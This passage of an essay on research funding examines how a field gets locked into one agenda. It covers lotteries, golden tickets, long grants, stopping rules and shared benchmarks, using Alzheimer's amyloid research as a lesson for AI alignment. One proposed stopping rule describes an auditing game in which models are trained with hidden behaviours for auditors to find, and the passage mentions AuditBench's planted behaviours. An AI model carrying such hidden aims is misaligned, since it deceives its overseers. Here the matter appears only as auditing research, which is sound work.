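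Their data also suggest that funding often continues after enthusiasm for a research area fades. In more than 80% of the collapsed areas, researchers acknowledged new grants after the collapse, and funding declined much more slowly than it had grown. Funders may have awarded some of those grants before the collapse. Even so, amyloid research is probably not unusual in keeping its funding after bad news. Its failure rate isn't unusual either, since most drugs aimed at other Alzheimer's targets also failed.

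An invented example shows how much these base rates matter. Suppose one large agenda in six is a mistake, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the mistaken agendas and 50% of the sound ones. The chance that an agenda with the sign is mistaken is:

(1/6 × 0.8) / (1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.24

If the sign appeared in only 20% of sound agendas, the chance that an agenda showing it was mistaken would rise to about 44%, which is still less than half.

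## Remedies and the evidence for them

Funders have tried several ways to sustain minority ideas. Those that measured the results mostly counted who won grants and how much the winners published, which is weak evidence about whether a field explored more theories. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these remedies led to a discovery the field would otherwise have missed.

### Reserving money for minority approaches

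The simplest remedy is to set aside part of a budget for work outside the dominant agenda. This is meant for review panels that honestly rank proposals one at a time and keep choosing the same idea. The panel still picks the best proposals, but it has to choose some of them from outside that agenda.

In the earlier example with 100 researchers and two methods, moving ten people from A to B raises the chance that at least one method succeeds from 0.60 to 0.64, about half the gain from the best possible split. In the version where returns fall slowly and everyone should work on A, the same move lowers that chance by less than one percentage point. A funder who doesn't know which version is more accurate could reasonably keep a small reserve for B, because the possible loss is smaller than the possible gain.

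But a small reserve would achieve little for a method that needs 30 people to make progress. Someone also has to decide what counts as a minority approach, and applicants will relabel their work to qualify. In Alzheimer's research a funder could classify projects by the drug's target, which is easy to check, but alignment has no such tidy categories. A project that trains a probe to detect an AI system misbehaving could count as interpretability, monitoring or AI control. There seems to be no good study of whether reserves lead to better research, so the case for them depends mostly on models like this one.

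### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals and grants are drawn at random from the rest. Suppose 100 proposals are good enough, ten of them are about an unpopular theory, and there is money for 20. A panel that slightly prefers the dominant theory might fund none of the ten. A draw would fund two of them on average and would have a 90% chance of funding at least one. The dominant theory would still get about 18 of the 20 grants, since most of the applicants work on it. A lottery can stop reviewers from worsening an imbalance among the applicants, but it can't correct it.

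In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, began drawing lots for its small research grants. British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives these figures for the first three years:

| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in a round | About 600 | Over 1,100 in the latest |
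| Asian or Asian British share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Share of awards to independent researchers or those outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

Asian researchers' share of awards rose by six percentage points, as did their share of applications, so the lottery may have worked mainly by changing who applied. That would help against lock-in, because some scientists with unusual ideas never apply. But the Academy counted people and universities, and doesn't report whether the winners' ideas were more varied.

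The Academy had also hoped to save its assessors work, but applications have risen. About 60% of applicants now pass the quality check, so around 660 people enter the draw in a large round, more than used to apply in total. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it is too soon to judge the research.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has more evidence about quality. From 2013 to 2021 its "Experiment!" programme gave 183 grants of up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering, and from 2017 it chose some of them by lot. Knoke describes the procedure in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. Staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120. A jury that didn't know the applicants' names rejected the unsuitable ones and chose the best 15 to 20. All the eligible proposals, including the jury's favourites, then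 went into a drum, and the Foundation drew the same number as the jury had chosen.

The share of grants going to women rose from one in six to one in four, which matched their share of applications. In both the jury's group and the lottery's group, 60% of projects led to publications. This is encouraging, but publication is a weak measure of success for a programme meant to produce breakthroughs. The groups were also small. If each had 70 projects, a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

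The result most relevant to lock-in is about which subjects won funding. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) summarises a talk by Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme. She reported that more projects from minority subject areas won funding under the lottery, and that small fields came closer to their fair share than they had under the jury alone.

Even so, the draw came late. More than 5,000 people applied over eight rounds, or about 625 a round, so the staff had already removed at least four-fifths of the applications. They were checking eligibility and fit with the programme, but in a field with a dominant theory, a similar check could remove most of the unusual ideas before the lottery.

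Holding the lottery first would avoid that. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) studied a scheme that drew lots and sent only the winners to reviewers. It estimated that the scheme cost 68% less than ordinary review, and women received 23% more of the funded projects than under the previous procedure. But an excellent proposal can lose before anyone reads it. Some peer review specialists object to any lottery because they think scientific quality should always decide.

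### Letting one enthusiastic reviewer decide

A more targeted remedy for averaged scores is to let a single reviewer overrule the panel. Each reviewer gets one "golden ticket" per funding round and can use it to fund a proposal directly. The tickets are meant for proposals that divide reviewers, as Ruth Itzhaki's herpes proposal did. If four reviewers read such a proposal and each has a 10% chance of using a ticket on it, it has about a 34% chance of being funded that way (1 − 0.9⁴).

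Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes between tickets used before the panel meets and tickets used after its discussion. Reviewers who use their tickets beforehand are less influenced by their colleagues, but may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. Reviewers who wait can avoid that waste, but may lose the nerve to support a proposal that everyone else has just criticised.

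The Volkswagen Foundation and Denmark's Villum Fonden use golden tickets. Feliciani warns that measuring their effect will take many years, because each round funds few projects that would have been rejected without a ticket. A reviewer could also use a ticket to help a friend. Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to explain in writing why they chose the proposal and why they expected the panel to reject it.

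The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an AI safety donor, applies a similar idea to its whole budget. In its "S-process", several recommenders separately estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation, and how quickly that value falls as the organisation receives more. Software then lets the recommenders take turns spending a little money wherever they think the next dollar would do the most good. The donors decide how much of the money each recommender controls.

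Suppose three recommenders control $1 million each. Two of them think a project is worthless, and the third thinks it is the best use of the first $400,000. If projects were funded by average score, it would probably get nothing, but under the S-process it gets $400,000. This adds variety only if the recommenders disagree. If they come from the same few organisations and read the same websites, they may make similar choices. There seems to be no controlled comparison of the S-process with an ordinary panel.

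The Volkswagen Foundation has tried a design that would allow such a comparison. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a 2024 funding round in which applicants judged one another's proposals and a normal panel also judged them. The Foundation promised to fund the choices of both. An AI safety funder could likewise use both its own panel and a separate group of judges, then follow both sets of projects.

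### Long grants to people

Most grants pay for a specific project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, instead funds biologists and lets them decide what to work on. Appointments run for about seven years, and HHMI renews more than 80% of them. Biologists whose appointments aren't renewed get two more years of support.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. After statistical adjustments, they estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse in citations than their own least-cited earlier work, and their papers used more novel keywords. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers suggests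 that the investigators were taking bigger risks.

The 96% figure is probably too high. Nintil, a blog that examined the study in detail, points out that the HHMI investigators were much stronger even before their appointments, when they averaged 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65. Azoulay and his co-authors adjusted for differences they could measure, but HHMI also interviews its candidates and may notice promise that publication records don't show.

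Long grants weaken review panels' influence, since a scientist with seven years of support can ignore what a panel would think. Private donors gave Rachael Neve similar independence by keeping her laboratory open. But HHMI looks for people who have already had a major success. In a locked-in field, most of them will be leaders of the dominant agenda, and long grants could strengthen their position. A funder worried about lock-in would need to choose some people whose ideas are out of favour.

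In alignment, the main attraction of personal grants may be that the recipient can change subject. A researcher funded for a three-year project on sparse autoencoders has a reason to finish it even if the method starts to look poor after six months, whereas one with a personal grant could switch to something else immediately.

Nintil also discusses a 2015 model that recommends almost the opposite policy, which is to fund many projects and end the ones that don't show early promise. Nintil objects that scientists propose what they expect funders to support, so they will stop proposing slow projects if they know those get cancelled. Each policy may suit different work, so a funder could match the length of a grant to the time a fair test takes.

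### A stopping rule for an interpretability project

Stopping rules deal with the excuses that supporters think of after a failure. Before the test begins, the team writes down which result would make it stop or shrink the project. For a team building a tool to find hidden aims in language models, the rule might look like this:

- Task: an outside group trains 100 models, each with a different hidden behaviour, and keeps the answers secret. AI auditors try to identify each behaviour without seeing the training data.
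- Baseline: the same auditors, with the same computing budget, use only conversation, including prompts that another AI system writes for them.
- Margin: with the new tool, the auditors must identify the behaviour in at least ten more of the 100 models than they do without it.
- Date: the outside group publishes the result by 31 December 2027.
- Consequence: if the tool falls short, the company moves half of the project's staff and computing power to other alignment work within three months. If it passes, the project keeps its budget for two more years.

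The baseline matters because interpretability tools have often looked useful until someone tried a simpler method. The auditors aren't given the training data because, in an earlier auditing game, searching it made the best new tool unnecessary.

How often the rule gives the wrong answer depends on the number of models. If the auditors can identify about half of the behaviours by conversation alone, and the two sets of audits are treated as independent, a useless tool would pass by luck about 9% of the time and a tool that adds 20 percentage points would fail about 6% of the time. With only 25 models, each error would happen nearly a quarter of the time, which would give the team a good excuse for ignoring a bad result.

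It should also agree in advance on which excuses are acceptable, and reject any others. For example, if conversation alone finds more than 90 of the behaviours, the models were too easy and the outside group has to make harder ones. Amyloid researchers could have done something similar by stating, before each trial, how much plaque a drug had to clear and at what stage of the disease.

A stopping rule can still end a project that works, and the early halt to the aducanumab trials may have been an example. This is one reason the rule above cuts the project by half instead of closing it. Managers can also ignore a rule they dislike, so the company should publish it before the test, when nobody knows whom the result will embarrass.

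The same rule would be unfair to Leo Gao's ambitious programme, which doesn't promise a useful auditing tool by 2027. Its supporters could choose a later date and a different task, such as replacing part of GPT-1 with an explanation while keeping a stated share of the model's performance. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but funders would still learn more from it than from an open-ended request for patience.

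### Making rivals take the same test

Besides setting stopping rules for individual projects, researchers can use a shared test to compare methods across a whole field. Biologists have done this for protein structure since 1994 through CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did far better than its rivals. Biologists who had never used the method could see that it worked, and the organisers didn't have to decide beforehand which approach deserved to win.

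Alignment research already has some of what it would need to run a contest like CASP. *AuditBench*, for instance, compared 13 sets of tools on the same models with planted behaviours. But nobody has a list of the real flaws in an advanced model to score results against, whereas CASP's organisers know each protein's true shape. If companies train their models and tools on a popular benchmark, scores will also rise without the models becoming safer. The organisers of an alignment contest would therefore have to keep some of the test secret and replace it often, which costs money and gives them a good deal of power over the field.

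Supporters of competing theories who disagree about what a fair test would be can design one together in an adversarial collaboration. They agree in advance on an experiment and on what each theory predicts, and neutral researchers carry it out.

The best-known recent example concerned two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system act as a whole, and its supporters expected to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. The researchers, called the Cogitate Consortium, showed pictures to 256 people and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

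The results, published in *Nature* in April 2025, conflicted with predictions from both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. The first theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while a picture was visible, and the researchers didn't find this. The second predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared, which was mostly missing.

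The dispute turned bitter well before publication. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central claims, and that press coverage had made the theory look better supported than it was. If they were right about the predictions, a failed prediction wouldn't have refuted the theory either.

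So an adversarial collaboration is unlikely to change the minds of a theory's supporters, but it can prevent some arguments about whether a test was fair. For example, if defenders of sparse autoencoders had helped design the test against a linear probe, they could have raised Sam Marks's objection beforehand and proposed a better test. The consciousness project took years, but a similar comparison in alignment might take weeks.

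All of these tests lose much of their value if researchers publish only the successes. Some journals now offer registered reports, for which they review the question and method and agree to publish whatever the result. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared such reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

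In Alzheimer's research, many failed attempts to find the amyloid clump Aβ*56 never reached a journal. Bhattacharya (2026), in *NIH Director Remarks*, told an Alzheimer's conference that the NIH would fund replication studies and make them easier to find. Alignment researchers could share negative results with little effort, because anyone can post them online. But these researchers are busy, and many work for companies that review what they publish.

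### The NIH drops its score cutoffs

The NIH has adopted one of these ideas on a large scale. About half of its institutes used to set a "payline", a score that a proposal normally had to beat. NIH (2025) announced that from January 2026 no institute would rely on paylines, and all should fund a range of topics and approaches. Reviewers still score each proposal, but the institute's director also considers what else the institute is funding.

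NIH leaders defended the change at a public webinar in August, transcribed in *Understanding NIH's Unified Funding Strategy* (NIH, 2026). Jon Lorsch, the deputy director for grants to outside researchers, said that under a strict payline, a proposal that divides its reviewers can fare the same as one they agree on. A director who reads the full reviews can tell the two apart.

Nora Volkow, who directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said that many high-scoring applications proposed much the same work her institute had funded for years. She also said that when money from a government stimulus package let the institute fund applications that had just missed the cutoff, those projects later did as well as the ones above it. This supports giving directors some flexibility near the cutoff, but doesn't show that they would choose well among proposals with much lower scores.

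The new system takes more staff time, since officials have to read and discuss far more than a number. NIH (2026) also conceded in a February blog post that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances.

Critics mostly worry about who will use the discretion. 27 UNIHTED's *Fact Check* (2026), written by current and recent NIH staff in a personal capacity, says the approach is reasonable if scientists make the decisions openly, but that there is no guarantee they will. In May 2026, 16 of the 27 institutes and centres had no permanent director. In *NIH Directors Decide, Except When HHS Says No*, formernih, who managed NIH grants for 22 years, writes that political appointees can now send back grants a director has approved, and cites *Nature*'s reporting that software searches applications for 235 disfavoured terms.

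Officials with discretion over grants can narrow a field. In 2026 the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, ended a University of Pittsburgh study that was tracking mental decline and Alzheimer's risk in 600 low-income African American residents. The team had already spent $7 million of its $9.6 million grant. Bhattacharya objected to the study's use of survey data and said that neighbourhood problems such as unemployment lay outside biomedical research. Whether or not he was right, the study was examining possible causes of Alzheimer's other than amyloid, work that a broader portfolio should include.

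Officials could also use their discretion against amyloid research for bad reasons. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department oversees the NIH, has given Congress a mistaken history of the hypothesis. If he pressed the institutes to act on that history, they could describe cuts to good amyloid research as portfolio balance. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Publishing the scores would help outsiders notice such abuses, but NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes to keep final scores secret even from the agency's own programme staff. They would learn only whether a proposal was in the top quarter, in the next quarter, or in the bottom half, which panels don't discuss. The NIH argues that this would stop people from relying too heavily on small differences in score. It would also hide whether officials had picked the best or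 the worst proposal in a group.

The White House has considered going further. *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge* (Mogensen) describes plans for a committee that would approve NIH grants, reportedly with the White House budget director as a member. The administration abandoned the executive order in September after senators objected, according to *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (Roll Call, 2026). *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reports that it could return in another form.

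A funder could keep most of the benefit of discretion, with less of the risk, by limiting it. The funder might let officials choose 15% of grants out of score order, but require them to publish the scores and a reason for each exception. An AI safety donor would need similar limits, because a few people already control much of the money and have no review panel to overrule.

### Recruiting from other disciplines

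The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tried to widen alignment research by bringing in newcomers. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. This support addresses two of the obstacles for newcomers, since a university economist, for example, usually lacks access to large models and contacts in the field.

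UK AISI's call received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the first 60 projects selected included work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. Something other than a lack of interest had probably kept outsiders away. It is too early to know what the projects will discover or how many of the researchers will stay in alignment.

People from many disciplines can still end up working on one agenda. The institute published a list of research questions to guide applicants. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* states that many of them focus on scalable oversight and debate, though it also invites proposals on other problems. But the institute assessed relevance when it cut the 800 applications to 101, so an economist with an unfamiliar idea might have done better by presenting it as research on debate. Publishing the share of rejected and successful proposals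 that addressed the listed questions would help show whether such proposals had an advantage.

Newcomers also need a second grant. When the first awards were announced in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised another round. AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who left another subject for a two-year project could then have to return to it or join an established agenda that has money to hire.

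### Is there time to spread the effort?

People who expect very capable AI within a few years may think the field should choose its best agenda now and put nearly everyone on it. On this view, every researcher exploring a long shot could instead be working on the method most likely to be ready in time. Lotteries and outside tests also take months to organise.

The usual reply is that a deadline also makes a wrong choice more damaging. Alzheimer's researchers could spend 20 years on drugs that failed and still have time to try others, but a field with six years can't recover from a mistake it discovers in the fifth year.

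Whether the field should pursue several methods at once depends on how much time it has and how much dividing its people would slow each method. Suppose method A has a 60% chance of working and takes four years to develop, while method B has a 30% chance and takes five. With 12 years available, the field can try A first and turn to B if it fails, which gives a 72% chance that one of them works. With only six years, the field has no time for a second attempt, so working on A alone gives a 60% chance. Starting both at once raises the chance back to 72%, provided that each method can still be developed within six years with fewer people.

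But if dividing the staff doubles the time each method takes, A needs eight years and B needs ten, so both miss the deadline and the chance of success falls to zero. The objection is therefore strongest for work that goes much faster with more people, such as building and running a large monitoring system. The reply is stronger for work that depends on a few people having a good idea, where adding a fiftieth researcher hardly speeds things up. Much of alignment research probably lies between these two kinds of work, and nobody has measured where.

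Some of the remedies take little time. A field that expects to have five years could spend three months, or 5% of that time, comparing its main methods on the same task.
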